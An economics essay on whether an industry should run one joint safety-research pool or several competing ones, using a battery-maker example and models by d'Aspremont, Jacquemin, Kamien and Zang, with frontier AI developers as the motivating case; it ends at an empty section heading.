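# One joint pool or several competing pools for industry safety research

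## What a research pool is and how to judge one

A research pool is an arrangement in which firms that compete for the same customers share their research results, set their research budgets jointly, or do both, while each still sells its own product. Joint research is common. Snyder and Vonortas (2005), in *Multiproject contact in research joint ventures*, counted 746 ventures that registered with the US Department of Justice between 1985 and 1998, and many others never registered. About half of the registered ventures had fewer than five members. Some joined firms from different industries, while others brought close rivals together, including 62 with at least five oil refiners each.

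Suppose six companies make home batteries, which occasionally catch fire. Each has engineers who could study why the cells overheat. The six could run one joint programme, form two rival programmes of three companies each, or keep working alone. A consolidated pool is a single pool that includes all or nearly all of an industry. Competing pools are two or more pools that each share among their own members but do not set out to share with each other. The companies' choice affects how much research they do, how many different ideas they try, what they tell each other and how easily they could fix prices. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, face the same choice in their safety research.

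### What the members decide

The battery makers have to decide whether to share results, whether to set budgets jointly, and who belongs to the pool. Deciding one of these doesn't settle the others. Two makers can agree on how much each will spend on overheating research without sharing their findings, or they can share their laboratory notebooks while each sets its own budget.

Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992), in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels*, treated research joint ventures and R&D cartels as different arrangements with different effects. Hinloopen (1998), in *Strategic R&D Cooperatives*, explains that the field needed this distinction because earlier work had assumed that an agreement to cooperate does not change the flow of information among members, and later authors then used the same names for different things. He defines an R&D cartel as a group whose members set their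 research budgets to maximise their combined profit, without necessarily sharing their results. In a research joint venture (RJV), each member chooses its own budget and all share their results in full. In an RJV cartel, members share their results in full and also set their budgets to maximise their combined profit.

| Arrangement | Do members share results? | Do they set budgets jointly? | Who belongs? | The six battery makers |
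|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate research | No | No | Each firm stands alone | Six programmes, six sets of findings |
| R&D cartel | Not necessarily | Yes | Some or all firms | The six agree on what each will spend; each may keep its findings |
| RJV | Yes, in full | No | Some or all firms | Each picks its own budget; all six see every result |
| RJV cartel | Yes, in full | Yes | Some or all firms | One budget plan and one body of results |
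| Competing pools | Within each pool only | Possibly, within each pool | Each firm joins one of several pools | Two groups of three, each with its own results |

Lawyers and statisticians use "research joint venture" more loosely. Snyder and Vonortas define it as any organisation that two or more participants control jointly and whose main purpose is research, so a venture in the official register could match several rows of the table. A pool also doesn't need its own laboratory. *R&D Cooperation and Competition* (Katz and Ordover, 1990) counts promises to license future patents to each other free of charge as cooperation, and even a standing custom of letting a rival's staff tour the plant.

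Katz and Ordover call all of these cooperation in advance, because the firms agree before anyone has done the research. Firms can also cooperate afterwards, when one sells a licence to a discovery it has already made. The six companies that work alone in the first row of the table may therefore still trade results later, and Katz and Ordover warn that comparing a pool to a case with no sharing at all overstates the pool's benefits.

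The table also simplifies by putting each firm in one pool, as Katz and Ordover's model does, whereas large companies often join many. About two-thirds of the participants that Snyder and Vonortas identified had joined only one registered venture, but General Motors had joined 141. A company that belongs to two supposedly competing pools can pass information between them. "Full" sharing is also an idealisation. Hinloopen notes that how much duplication a pool avoids depends on how often members exchange results, whether they disclose everything, and the kind of research, since general findings are easier to share than product development.

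### Spillovers, free-riding and the product market

A company cannot keep everything it learns to itself, because a rival can buy its battery and take it apart. Economists call the fraction of a firm's or pool's research that outsiders get without paying the spillover, written β. It runs from 0, when nothing leaks, to 1, when everything does. Katz and Ordover distinguish leaks during a project, when a rival learns how to complete one stage by watching another firm's success, from leaks of the finished invention.

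With β in hand, one can say how much research a given firm is able to use. This is its accessible research:

accessible research = the firm's own research + its partners' shared research + β × the research of all other firms

Suppose each of six battery makers does 10 units of research and β is 0.2. A company working alone can use its own 10 units and a fifth of the other 50, which makes 20. In a pool of three, it can use the pool's 30 units and a fifth of the 30 outside, which makes 36. In a consolidated pool with full sharing, it can use all 60. These figures only illustrate the definition, because they are based on fixed budgets of 10 and no two laboratories making the same discovery. A firm may well spend more or less once it has partners.

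Companies reason this way when they join. Wright, in *The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984*, cites an estimate by Control Data Corporation, a founding member of the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a large research consortium in Austin, Texas. Control Data expected its $14 million investment to give it access, within three years, to results that cost about $119 million to produce. That figure is a member's own forecast, and it measures the cost of the research rather than its value to Control Data.

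Free-riding means using research that others paid for while contributing less than one's share. Wright has in mind outsiders, such as a company that copies a venture's advances through reverse engineering, but members can free-ride too. *Cooperation in the Classroom* (Goeree and Hinloopen, 2005) describes a teaching game in which two student sellers first invest in research and then sell identical widgets. Research lowers a seller's production costs by the square root of the amount invested. In the version with full sharing, if one seller invests 25 and the other nothing, both sellers' costs fall by 5.

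A seller that pays for shared research can end up facing a stronger competitor, because partners in the laboratory still compete for customers in the product market. Two battery makers, for example, may share a test for overheating and then bid against each other for a builder's order. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, by d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, distinguishes this arrangement, in which firms cooperate at a "precompetitive stage" and remain rivals afterwards, from agreements that extend to common policies on the product itself. The US *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* makes a similar distinction. It protects joint ventures for research, but its definition of a joint venture excludes agreements to divide a market between competitors and exchanges of prices or sales figures that the venture does not reasonably need.

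To work out how much a firm loses when a competitor gets stronger, economists have to specify how the firms compete. Many models use Cournot competition, in which each firm chooses how much to sell and the price depends on the total. In the classroom game, the price is 40 minus the number of widgets on the market. If the sellers bring 8 and 7, each widget sells for 25. If the second seller brings 10 instead, the price drops to 22 for both. The usual alternative is Bertrand competition, in which firms choose prices. Kamien and colleagues analyze both, because the form of competition affects how much a firm loses when it helps a rival cut costs.

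### What "better" can mean

One way to judge which arrangement is better for battery safety is to compare how much accessible research each produces. Total spending is a poor measure of this, because members who share everything no longer each pay for the same experiment. Hinloopen points out that they can therefore spend less without learning less. Katz and Ordover add that when only part of an industry cooperates, the firms' total research spending doesn't measure the gain to society.

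Variety among research projects also matters. If nobody yet knows why the cells overheat, three teams testing different explanations are more useful than three teams testing the same one. A pool can deliberately spread its teams across explanations, which Katz and Ordover count among the possible gains from coordination. Hinloopen expects members who share the risk of failure to consider bolder projects. He thinks a pool might also move faster, since a joint fund has money ready while a single firm would still be negotiating with its bank.

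A remedy prevents no fires until manufacturers fit it, so adoption matters too. Sharing knowledge costs little compared with discovering it, which is why Katz and Ordover regard wide distribution as the most efficient outcome once a result exists. The last test is harm to the public, which must count both the fires a pool prevents and the harm it could do, for example if members use its meetings to agree on prices.

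An arrangement can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. A joint programme that spends its whole budget on the most promising new electrolyte may finish early, but if the electrolyte fails, the industry has no alternative. A pool can get a remedy adopted quickly by writing it into a common standard. Hinloopen warns that such a standard can also shut newcomers out of the market, and that the industry is more likely to adopt the standard when more firms belong to the pool.

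Hinloopen traces another, older difficulty to the economist Kenneth Arrow. Once a discovery exists, society gains most if everyone may use it, but a company that expects everyone to use its discoveries has less reason to pay for them. Agreeing in advance to share costs and results eases this problem among members, but not between members and outsiders.

The choice of measure can therefore decide which arrangement looks better. Kamien and colleagues compare arrangements by adding firms' profits to consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid. Kamien and Zang (1993), in *Competing Research Joint Ventures*, compare one research joint venture cartel with several competing ones by the resulting product prices. Both measures are sensible for research that makes a product cheaper, but they leave out harm to third parties, such as neighbours whose homes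 a battery fire could reach.

### How safety research differs from cost-cutting research

Even research that only lowers costs benefits people who did not pay for it. Katz and Ordover cite estimates by Bernstein and Nadiri that in 1981 society's return on research was roughly double the investing firm's in chemicals and non-electrical machinery, and about ten times as high in scientific instruments. The extra return goes partly to customers and partly to other firms.

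Katz and Ordover show where the gap comes from. Let eᵢ be what firm i spends on research and πᵢ its profit after paying for it. If a pool sets budgets jointly, it raises the firm's spending until one more dollar adds nothing to the members' combined profit:

∂πᵢ/∂eᵢ + Σ ∂πⱼ/∂eᵢ = 0, where j runs over the firm's partners

The best level for society, if consumer surplus is S, satisfies a longer condition:

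∂πᵢ/∂eᵢ + Σ ∂πⱼ/∂eᵢ + ∂S/∂eᵢ = 0, where j runs over every other firm

The pool therefore ignores the interests of consumers and the profits of non-members. A larger pool has fewer non-members, and a pool of the whole industry has none.

Safety research requires one more term, H, for the harm to people who neither make nor buy the product. Research that reduces H has a benefit of −∂H/∂eᵢ, which belongs in society's condition but is missing from the pool's. Adding firms to the pool does not bring this benefit into its condition, because the people harmed are not firms. To the extent that lawsuits, insurance premiums and regulation make the manufacturer pay for the harm, its profits already reflect it. The rest of the benefit goes to people who pay nothing for the research.

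Safety research also varies in how far it sets firms against each other. Research toward a battery that never burns is rivalrous, because the company that invents one will take customers from the other five. A better method for tracing the cause of a fire wins few customers for anyone, but it reduces a danger that all six share. Each maker may gain from another's success if one bad fire frightens buyers away from home batteries altogether. In 1986, Wright classed earlier joint efforts on health and safety as "noncompetitive", in contrast to the "precompetitive" ventures of his own day. That label fits the method for tracing fires but not the fireproof battery, so we cannot tell from the word "safety" alone whether partners will want each other to succeed.

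### Where the question came from

The research question grew out of American worry about Japan, whose trade ministry had organised and helped to fund large joint projects among Japanese firms. According to the National Academies, the founders of the research consortium MCC had set it up largely in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project in artificial intelligence. The US Congress responded with the *National Cooperative Research Act of 1984*, which required courts to weigh a joint research venture's benefits against its harm to competition and exempted registered ventures from the usual triple damages. The central economic models came after the act, although Goeree and Hinloopen describe it as a response to economic theory. Katz's *An Analysis of Cooperative Research and Development* (1986) studied firms that agree beforehand to share a project's costs and results, and d'Aspremont and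 Jacquemin added their model of two rivals in 1988. In 1992, Kamien and his co-authors studied the separate effects of sharing results and setting budgets jointly, and in 1993 they studied the number of pools.

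## How sharing results and setting budgets jointly change the amount of research

The model that d'Aspremont and Jacquemin published in 1988 is the simplest setting in which to see what a joint budget does to research. It has two firms that make the same product, say two battery makers, and it runs in two stages. The firms first choose how much research to do. Each then sees what the other has achieved and decides how many batteries to make. If Q is the total number of batteries, the price is a − Q, and firm i faces two costs:

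unit cost = A − xᵢ − βxⱼ

research cost = γxᵢ²/2

A is the cost of making one battery before any research. x is the amount by which a firm's own research lowers that cost, so x = 10 means $10 off each battery. Research spending rises with the square of x, so a firm pays four times as much for twice the reduction. A fraction β of each firm's result reaches the other, so firm i's accessible research is xᵢ + βxⱼ.

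### What each firm chooses

To solve the model, start with the second stage. Once the unit costs cᵢ and cⱼ are in place, firm i's best quantity is (a − cᵢ − qⱼ)/2, where qⱼ is the other firm's quantity. When both firms do their best against each other,

qᵢ = (a − 2cᵢ + cⱼ)/3

The firm's margin on each battery also equals qᵢ, so it earns qᵢ² before paying for research. Substituting the unit costs gives

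qᵢ = [(a − A) + (2 − β)xᵢ + (2β − 1)xⱼ]/3

In the first stage, a firm that acts alone raises xᵢ until the next unit of research adds as much to its bill as to its earnings:

(2/3)(2 − β)qᵢ = γxᵢ

The firms are identical and choose the same x, which works out as

x (separate budgets) = 2(2 − β)(a − A) / [9γ − 2(2 − β)(1 + β)]

If the two firms set their budgets jointly, they also count what firm i's research does to firm j's earnings. That adds a term to the condition:

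(2/3)(2 − β)qᵢ + (2/3)(2β − 1)qⱼ = γxᵢ

and the solution becomes

x (joint budget) = 2(1 + β)(a − A) / [9γ − 2(1 + β)²]

The second formula is the first with 1 + β in place of 2 − β. Joint budgeting therefore raises research when β is above 1/2, since 1 + β is then larger than 2 − β, and lowers it when β is below 1/2.

### Why the balance falls at one half

Suppose firm i cuts its unit cost by one more dollar. The other firm learns enough to cut its own unit cost by β dollars, which raises its sales by 2β/3 units. But firm i also makes more batteries and pushes the price down, which reduces the other firm's sales by 1/3 of a unit. The net change in the other firm's sales is (2β − 1)/3 units. At β = 1/2 the two effects cancel, so if firm i starts to care about the other firm's profit, it has no reason to change its research.

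Hinloopen explains the result with two terms that Kamien and his co-authors introduced. The "competitive-advantage externality" is the harm a firm does to itself when its discoveries leak to a rival. It always discourages research, and it accounts for the −β in 2 − β. The "combined-profits externality" is the effect of a firm's research on the other firms' profits, which can be good or bad. Firms take the first into account whether or not they cooperate, but they take the second into account only when they have a joint budget.

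The threshold stays at 1/2 with more than two firms. If six battery makers sell the same product, one more dollar of cost reduction at one of them changes each competitor's sales by (2β − 1)/7, which also changes sign at β = 1/2. The threshold does depend on how closely the products compete. Suppose that an extra battery from a rival lowers the price of a firm's own batteries by s dollars instead of one, with s between 0 and 1. The effect on the partner then has the sign of 2β − s, so the threshold drops to s/2. Two makers whose batteries serve mostly different buyers, with s = 0.4, would do more research under a joint budget whenever β exceeded 0.2. In Hinloopen's more general model, which also covers firms that compete on price, whether a joint budget increases research likewise depends on how similar the products are, and also on the number of firms.

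The same reasoning applies to research that doesn't cut costs. A joint budget increases research that adds to the profits of a firm's partners and reduces research that mainly takes their customers. Work on tracing the cause of battery fires takes few customers from anyone, so it could increase even if very little leaked. Research towards a fireproof battery could take many more, so more of its results would have to leak for a joint budget to increase it.

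d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990), in an erratum to *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, expect β to be larger for general research than for the development of a particular product, because general findings are harder for a firm to keep to itself. They also expect β to be larger in industries with standardised products, where a rival can more easily build a leaked finding into its own product.

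### A worked example

In this example, no one will pay more than $190 for a battery, and a battery costs $100 to make before any research, so a − A = 90. We also assume γ = 4. The table shows how much research each firm does at several spillover levels, and the amount that would be best for firms and customers together.

| Spillover β | Separate budgets | Joint budget | Best for firms and customers |
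|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.3 | 5.3 | 11.3 |
| 0.2 | 10.2 | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| 0.5 | 8.6 | 8.6 | 20.0 |
| 0.8 | 6.8 | 11.0 | 28.1 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 12.9 | 36.0 |

The last column comes from adding consumer surplus to profits. When each firm sells q batteries, customers gain 2q² and the two firms together earn 2q² before research costs, so the total to maximise is 4q² − γx². The best x is

x (welfare) = 4(1 + β)(a − A) / [9γ − 4(1 + β)²]

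This standard takes competition in the product market as given and sets only how much research the firms should do. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin used a more demanding standard, in which a planner also raises output until the price equals the cost of production. Under their standard, each firm should do 16.5 units of research at β = 0.2 and 34.0 at β = 0.8.

By either standard, firms do too little research under both arrangements at β = 0.2 and at β = 0.8. Separate firms come closer to the right amount at β = 0.2 (10.2 against 6.5 for the joint budget), and the joint budget comes closer at β = 0.8 (11.0 against 6.8 for separate firms). At β = 0, separate firms do exactly the right amount. Each firm ignores what customers gain from its research, which would normally leave research too low, but it also ignores the sales it takes from its rival, and in this model the two errors cancel out. A joint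 budget accounts for the rival's lost sales but still ignores customers' gains, so research falls by half.

Members gain from a joint budget even when it cuts research. At β = 0.2, it raises each firm's profit from 953 to 978 and the price of a battery from $121.80 to $124.80. Customers lose more than the firms gain, so the sum of profits and consumer surplus falls from 4,230 to 4,083. But O'Sullivan points out in *Less Is More?* that if all output is exported and the government counts only its own country's gains, a joint budget is at least as good as separate ones at every spillover level.

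At β = 0.8, a joint budget benefits both firms and customers. It raises profits and lowers the price from $121.80 to $116.80. With separate budgets, each firm does a third less research than at β = 0.2, but the price is the same because each receives more of what the other discovers.

### Sharing the results as well

In that example, a joint budget doesn't change how much information flows between the firms, so if β is 0.2 before they cooperate, it is still 0.2 afterwards. This makes the arrangement an R&D cartel. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin conceded in their erratum that members of a cooperative agreement will usually learn more from each other than outsiders do, and that β would reach 1 with perfect communication, for example in a joint laboratory.

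Kamien and colleagues compared separate research, joint budgets alone, shared results alone, and joint budgets with shared results. The next table makes the same comparison for the battery makers, with β = 1 where the firms share their results and β = 0.2 where they don't. It keeps the 1988 cost function, which differs from the one in the 1992 paper.

| Arrangement | Each firm's own research | Total cut in each firm's unit cost | Price | Profit per firm | Profits plus consumer surplus |
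|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate research | 10.2 | 12.3 | $121.80 | 953 | 4,230 |
| R&D cartel | 6.5 | 7.8 | $124.80 | 978 | 4,083 |
| RJV | 5.6 | 11.3 | $122.50 | 1,076 | 4,430 |
| RJV cartel | 12.9 | 25.7 | $112.90 | 1,157 | 5,290 |

Sharing results without a joint budget lowers each firm's total cost reduction from 12.3 to 11.3. A firm working separately at β = 0.2 sells 0.6 more batteries for each dollar it takes off its own cost. In an RJV, its partner's cost falls by the same dollar, so the firm sells only a third of a battery more. It therefore cuts its research from 10.2 to 5.6. Each firm can now use both firms' results, but twice 5.6 is still less than the 12.3 it had before.

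If firms keep separate budgets, moving to full sharing lowers the total cost reduction whenever the starting spillover β is between 0 and 1, not only when it is 0.2. The total rises and falls with (2 − β)(1 + β), which equals 2 when β is 0 or 1 and is higher everywhere in between. Kamien and colleagues also found, in their own model, that full sharing with separate budgets lowers the rate of technological improvement and raises prices.

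When the firms also set a joint budget, full sharing has the opposite effect. Each dollar of cost reduction helps both members equally, and because the members count both gains, each raises its research to 12.9. The total cost reduction is 25.7, more than twice what separate firms achieve. In the 1992 paper, the RJV cartel gives the highest sum of profits and consumer surplus when firms compete on quantity, and in most cases when they compete on price. Kamien and Zang started from this ranking and asked whether several such pools might do better than one.

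The RJV row shows how the verdict depends on the measure. Customers pay slightly more than they would with separate research, and the batteries cost slightly more to make. But the sum of profits and consumer surplus is higher, because each firm's research bill falls from 209 to 63 and the firms lose little from spending less. The RJV is therefore worse than separate research when judged by the level of technology, but better when judged by total profits and consumer surplus. For safety research, there is a good case for judging by the level of technology, because the people a fire might hurt get nothing from the firms' savings.

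Firms can also reach the RJV cartel's result without setting their budgets jointly. Katz (1986) studied a game in which firms decide whether to join a cooperative, agree on how to share costs and results, choose how much research to do, and then sell their products. Research can rise if members share costs while the flow of knowledge stays the same, but it can fall if they share more knowledge and each pays its own costs. When n members share results in full and each pays 1/n of the members' total research costs, they choose the amount of research that maximises their combined profit.

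In the battery makers' RJV, half the benefit of each firm's research goes to its partner. If the partner also pays half the cost, the firm's share of the cost matches its share of the benefit, and it chooses 12.9 voluntarily. Cost sharing can also reduce research. When nothing leaks or passes between the members, Katz's firms can make each member pay more than the cost of its own projects, which is in effect a private tax on research.

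Katz found that royalty-free cross-licensing, in which firms let each other use their discoveries for free, lowers innovation even though it makes each unit of research more useful. This happens because the firms share results while each still pays the full cost of its own research. He expected industry-wide agreements to do the most good when firms compete weakly in the product market, when knowledge would leak anyway, when members can share a large part of what they learn, and when the work is basic research rather than development. Weak competition matters a great deal because if two firms with equal costs sell identical goods and compete only on price, any saving they share passes to customers through lower prices, and neither firm has a reason to pay for the research.

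### Whether results or spending spill over

In the 1988 model, research results spill over between firms. If one firm's laboratory cuts its unit cost by $10 and β is 0.8, the other firm's unit cost falls by $8, in addition to any reduction from its own research. In the model by Kamien and colleagues, research spending spills over instead. Each firm's effective research budget is its own spending plus a fraction β of each rival's, and this total reduces the firm's unit cost with diminishing returns.

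Whether results or spending spill over changes how much a pool can achieve. With a research budget of 200 and γ = 4, one laboratory that spends it all gets a cost reduction of 10. If two laboratories spend 100 each, each finds a reduction of 7.07 by itself. When results spill over, each firm ends up with 7.07 × (1 + β), which exceeds 10 once β passes 0.41. At full spillover (β = 1) it is 14.1, about 40 per cent more than one laboratory achieves with the same budget. When spending spills over, two laboratories never do better than one, and they match it only at β = 1.

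Amir, Jin and Troege, in *On additive spillovers and returns to scale in R&D*, used this comparison to test whether a model makes economic sense. They argued that a given sum should always cut costs by more in one laboratory than when split between two independent ones with natural spillovers between them. Models with spending spillovers broadly pass this test, but models with result spillovers generally fail it when research has diminishing returns, as in the 1988 model.

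Amir (2000), in *Modelling imperfectly appropriable R&D via spillovers*, had already compared the two models and concluded that they are fundamentally different. In the 1998 working paper of the same title, Amir reported that the models' key conclusions and policy advice conflict fully or partly. Amir also argued, on three criteria, that d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's 1988 model is invalid for large spillovers, the range in which they recommend cooperation.

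To measure the difference in the battery example, suppose that spending spills over instead of results, and that a single isolated laboratory is exactly as productive as before. With separate budgets, each firm's total cost reduction is then 2(2 − β)(a − A)/[9γ − 2(2 − β)]. With a joint budget, 1 + β again replaces 2 − β.

| Total cut in each firm's unit cost, starting from β = 0.2 | Results spill over | Spending spills over |
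|---|---|---|
| Separate research | 12.3 | 10.0 |
| R&D cartel | 7.8 | 6.4 |
| RJV | 11.3 | 5.3 |
| RJV cartel | 25.7 | 11.3 |

In both columns, the threshold for a joint budget is β = 1/2, sharing alone lowers the cost reduction, and the RJV cartel ranks first. The cartel's cost reduction is more than double that of separate firms in the first column, but only about an eighth larger in the second.

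The RJV does much worse when spending spills over. Its cost ranking falls from third-lowest to last, behind the R&D cartel. When separate firms begin to share, the sum of profits and consumer surplus drops from 4,111 to 3,980, whereas it rose in the first version. A government deciding whether to encourage firms to share findings without agreeing on budgets could therefore get opposite advice, depending on which model its economists used.

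Amir also showed that a change to the 1988 model's cost function makes all its outcomes match those of the other model. In this example, multiplying γ by 1 + β is enough, which makes research more expensive as more of it leaks. The original model in effect omits this extra cost, and the omission is greatest in a pool that shares everything.

Which version is more realistic depends on how much the laboratories' findings overlap. If two teams reliably discover different things, their results add up, roughly as in the 1988 model. If both are working through the same list of possible causes, a second team's spending is more like extra money for the first. When nobody knows which case applies, the 1992 version is the safer guide because it doesn't include gains to the pool that come only from having two laboratories.

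### Unequal firms, uncertain results and broken promises

The figures so far assume identical firms. *R&D and Production Behavior of Asymmetric Duopoly Subject to Knowledge Spillovers* (Lukatch and Plasmans, 2000) adapts the 1988 model to firms of different sizes. Suppose the two makers in our example share all results, but one starts with a unit cost of $100 and the other with $115. With separate budgets, the larger, lower-cost firm chooses 6.4 units of research and the smaller firm 3.9. A joint budget that maximises their combined profit sets 11.8 units for each. The larger firm's profit then rises from 1,395 to 1,559, while the smaller firm's falls from 519 to 498 because it pays for half the research but sells fewer of the improved batteries.

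Both firms still do better than they would with no pool and a spillover of 0.2. But the smaller firm would rather share results and keep control of its own budget, the arrangement that produces the least research. The larger firm can solve this by paying more than half of the cost.

Even identical firms may gain from unequal budgets. O'Sullivan, Salant and Shaffer (1998) found that for some combinations of spillovers and research costs, a pool raises both profits and welfare by having one member do more research than the other. Uneven research costs more in total, since each firm's research bill rises with the square of its result, but it leaves one firm with much lower production costs and a larger share of production. In the duopoly here, unequal budgets are better only if γ is below 2(1 − β)². With γ at 4, equal budgets are better at every spillover level.

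The firms in these models also know exactly what their research will deliver. Uncertainty about the size of an improvement changes little. If chance raises or lowers each firm's result by an amount that doesn't depend on its spending, firms that care only about average profit choose the same budgets as before. The comparison is harder when research either succeeds or fails. Brunner, Letina and Schmutzler (2022), in *Research Joint Ventures*, model firms that choose which projects to fund, and a firm that fails may still obtain its rival's successful innovation. Competition then has several possible equilibria, so there is no single amount of separate research to compare with a pool's. Hinloopen adds that if only the first successful firm will profit and the others will have to leave the industry, the firms may agree not to start the race.

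The models also assume that members who plan research together still compete on price. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin worked out what happens if members collude on price as well. At β = 0.8, each firm's research rises from 11.0 to 12.7 because the firms keep more of the gains from research, but the price of a battery rises from $116.80 to $133.60. More research therefore doesn't prove that a pool is good for customers. At β = 0.2, price collusion also raises each firm's research, from 6.5 to 7.4, but firms that compete on both research and price do more, at 10.2. The 1988 article ranked full collusion second only to the social optimum for the amount of research when β is 0.4 or less, but the erratum ranked competition at both stages second instead.

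The last assumption is that members keep to the budget. In the RJV cartel, each firm is supposed to do 12.9 units of research, and each earns 1,157 if both comply. If one firm quietly cuts back to 6.1, it saves most of its research bill and still uses everything its partner finds. Its profit rises to 1,245, while its partner's falls to 987. If both firms do this, they end up back in the plain RJV, where each does 5.6 units of research. Majewski notes in *How Do Consortia Organize Collaborative R&D?* that rivalry may lead members to shirk or even secretly take a partner's technology, and that economists have paid little attention to how real consortia prevent this.

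Katz is more hopeful because he thinks firms can easily monitor what goes into research. A partner can check a payroll, but it is harder to check whether the other firm has sent its best engineers, and splitting the bill equally doesn't solve that problem.

With low spillovers, members are instead tempted to do more research than they agreed to. At β = 0.2, the R&D cartel sets each firm's research at only 6.5 units, and a member that secretly did 10.5 would raise its profit from 978 to 1,004 at its partner's expense. The public would gain from this breach. Katz therefore saw little danger that joint ventures would hold back innovation, provided that each member remains free to do its own research outside the venture.

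## One pool compared with several competing pools

In the two-firm example, the RJV cartel cut costs more than any other arrangement. But with only two firms, any pool includes the whole industry. A larger industry could have several competing RJV cartels, and Kamien and Zang asked in 1993 whether several might do better than one.

Kamien and Zang studied firms that do cost-cutting research and then compete in the product market. They found that splitting a single industry-wide research cartel into competing ones lowers prices in some circumstances, and that in those circumstances having exactly two cartels is best.

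The usual argument against a single pool is that it removes competition in research. *Information Sharing and the Stability of Cooperation in Research Joint Ventures* (Atallah, 2000) reports that Kamien and Zang, and the US Department of Justice in 1985, raised the concern that an industry-wide pool may become complacent. One possible reason is that a firm that shares every discovery with all its competitors gains no advantage over them, so it has less reason to make discoveries.

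### A simplified version with equal pools

The model below illustrates this trade-off by extending the two-firm battery example to more firms. It is simpler than Kamien and Zang's analysis, so its thresholds are not theirs.

Suppose n battery makers form equal pools of k firms each. Members share all results and set their budgets jointly, and no results leak between pools. As before, the price is a − Q, a battery costs A to make before any research, and a firm that does x units of research pays γx²/2. Each firm's accessible research is z = kx, which lowers its unit cost by z dollars.

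When one member finds a way to save another dollar per battery, the unit costs of all k members fall by a dollar. Each member's sales rise by n/(n + 1) because its own cost is lower, and fall by 1/(n + 1) for each of its k − 1 partners, whose costs are lower too. The net gain is (n − k + 1)/(n + 1). A pool that counts the profits of all k members therefore chooses x so that

2kq(n − k + 1)/(n + 1) = γx

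where q is each firm's output, which equals (a − A + z)/(n + 1). Solving for accessible research gives

z = 2T(a − A)/[γ(n + 1)² − 2T], where T = k²(n − k + 1)

A higher T means more accessible research, which lowers the price, so the arrangement with the highest T has the lowest price. T includes the square of k, the number of members, because each member can use the findings of k firms and the pool counts the gains of k firms when it sets the budget. The other part of T, n − k + 1, is the incentive to beat outsiders. It shrinks as the pool grows and equals 1 when there are no outsiders left.

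T is n² for one pool and (n²/4)(n/2 + 1) for two pools, so it is larger for two pools only if n is greater than 6. The table gives each firm's accessible research when a − A = 100 and γ = 20.

| Number of firms | One pool | Two pools | Four pools | Separate research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 6.8 | 5.0 | Same as separate | 1.6 |
| Eight | 8.6 | 11.0 | 3.6 | 1.0 |

When eight firms share one pool, another dollar of cost reduction raises each member's sales by only a ninth of a battery, because every other firm's cost falls too. If they split into two pools of four, it raises each member's sales by five-ninths of a battery, so each firm does 2.7 units of research instead of 1.1. Each firm can then use only half of the industry's findings, but that half is still more than the eight firms would produce in a single pool. In an industry of four firms, the extra incentive from splitting is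 too weak to make up for the lost sharing. With six firms, each has access to 7.9 units of research under either arrangement.

In this model, having more than two equal pools is never best. Dividing eight firms into two pools gives each pool a strong rival. Dividing them again into four pools raises n − k + 1 only from 5 to 7, while k² drops from 16 to 4. The same holds for any number of firms, because k(n − k + 1) increases with k until a pool contains about half the industry. This matches Kamien and Zang's result that two pools are best when splitting helps.

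### Leakage between the pools

Now let a fraction β of each pool's findings reach the firms outside it. T becomes

T = k[1 + (1 − β)(n − k)][k + β(n − k)]

and two pools beat one if

n > 2(3 − β)/(1 − β²)

This threshold is about 5.8 firms at β = 0.2, 6.7 at β = 0.5 and 12.2 at β = 0.8.

Leakage gives each firm in competing pools access to some of the other pool's findings, but it also weakens the incentive to produce findings, because an advantage that rivals partly share wins fewer customers. When leakage is low, the two effects nearly cancel, and two pools benefit slightly overall, which is why the threshold drops from 6 to 5.8. At β = 0.2, six battery makers would have 8.1 units of accessible research in two pools and 7.9 in one.

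The loss of incentive dominates when leakage is heavy. With eight firms split into two pools, accessible research falls from 11.1 at β = 0.2 to 9.8 at β = 0.5 and 6.8 at β = 0.8. A single pool has no outsiders to leak to, so its accessible research stays at 8.6, which is more than two pools provide once β passes 0.64. When everything leaks, every firm sees all the research under either arrangement, but two pools produce only 4.1 because each ignores how its discoveries benefit the four firms outside it.

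Yi (1998), in *Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers*, reached a similar conclusion in a more general model. When spillovers are high, the socially efficient outcome is one coalition of all firms, but firms rarely form it on their own because of free-riding. Yi and Shin published a version of this model in 2000. Heumesser (2008), in *Designing Research Coalition in Promoting GEOSS*, explains that this version assumes findings spread as freely between coalitions as within them, and that any increase in one firm's research raises the other firms' profits. Under these assumptions, a member of a larger coalition does more research because its coalition takes into account the gains of more firms.

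The second assumption matters most. In the battery model, research by a pool of k firms reduces outsiders' sales unless β is above k/(k + 1), which is 0.8 for a pool of four. Yi's conclusion therefore applies to general findings that a company cannot keep to itself, but not to a design it can keep secret.

β may also depend on how the pools work. In Atallah's model, sharing among members increases the amount that leaks to outsiders. Two pools that share thoroughly might then leak too much to each other to remain strong rivals.

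### If the laboratories find the same things

So far, the findings of different laboratories have added up. If research spending adds up instead, as in the 1992 model by Kamien and colleagues, and a single isolated laboratory is as productive as before, T becomes

T = k[1 + (1 − β)(n − k)]

and two pools beat one if n > 2/(1 − β).

| Leakage between pools (β) | Firms needed if results add up | Firms needed if spending adds up |
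|---|---|---|
| 0 | More than 6 | More than 2 |
| 0.2 | More than 5.8 | More than 2.5 |
| 0.5 | More than 6.7 | More than 4 |
| 0.8 | More than 12.2 | More than 10 |

Two pools do better in the last column because merging them produces a smaller gain. When the laboratories' results are added together, a merged pool gets every laboratory's first and cheapest discoveries, and all of them count. When their spending is added together instead, the merged pool reaches diminishing returns sooner, but merging still removes just as much rivalry.

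In a four-firm industry without leakage, each firm now has access to 2.5 units of research with two pools and 1.6 with one. In an eight-firm industry, the figures are 2.5 and 1.0. Firms that don't pool do exactly as well as those in a single pool in both industries, although they duplicate one another's work. The best number of equal pools is again never more than two.

The case for one pool in an industry of four or six firms therefore depends heavily on whether the laboratories would discover different things. If they would, combining their findings is worth the loss of rivalry, except when there are six firms and a little leakage. If they are working through the same list of ideas, two pools cut costs more, as long as less than half of the findings leak with four firms, or less than two-thirds with six.

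### The price of a race

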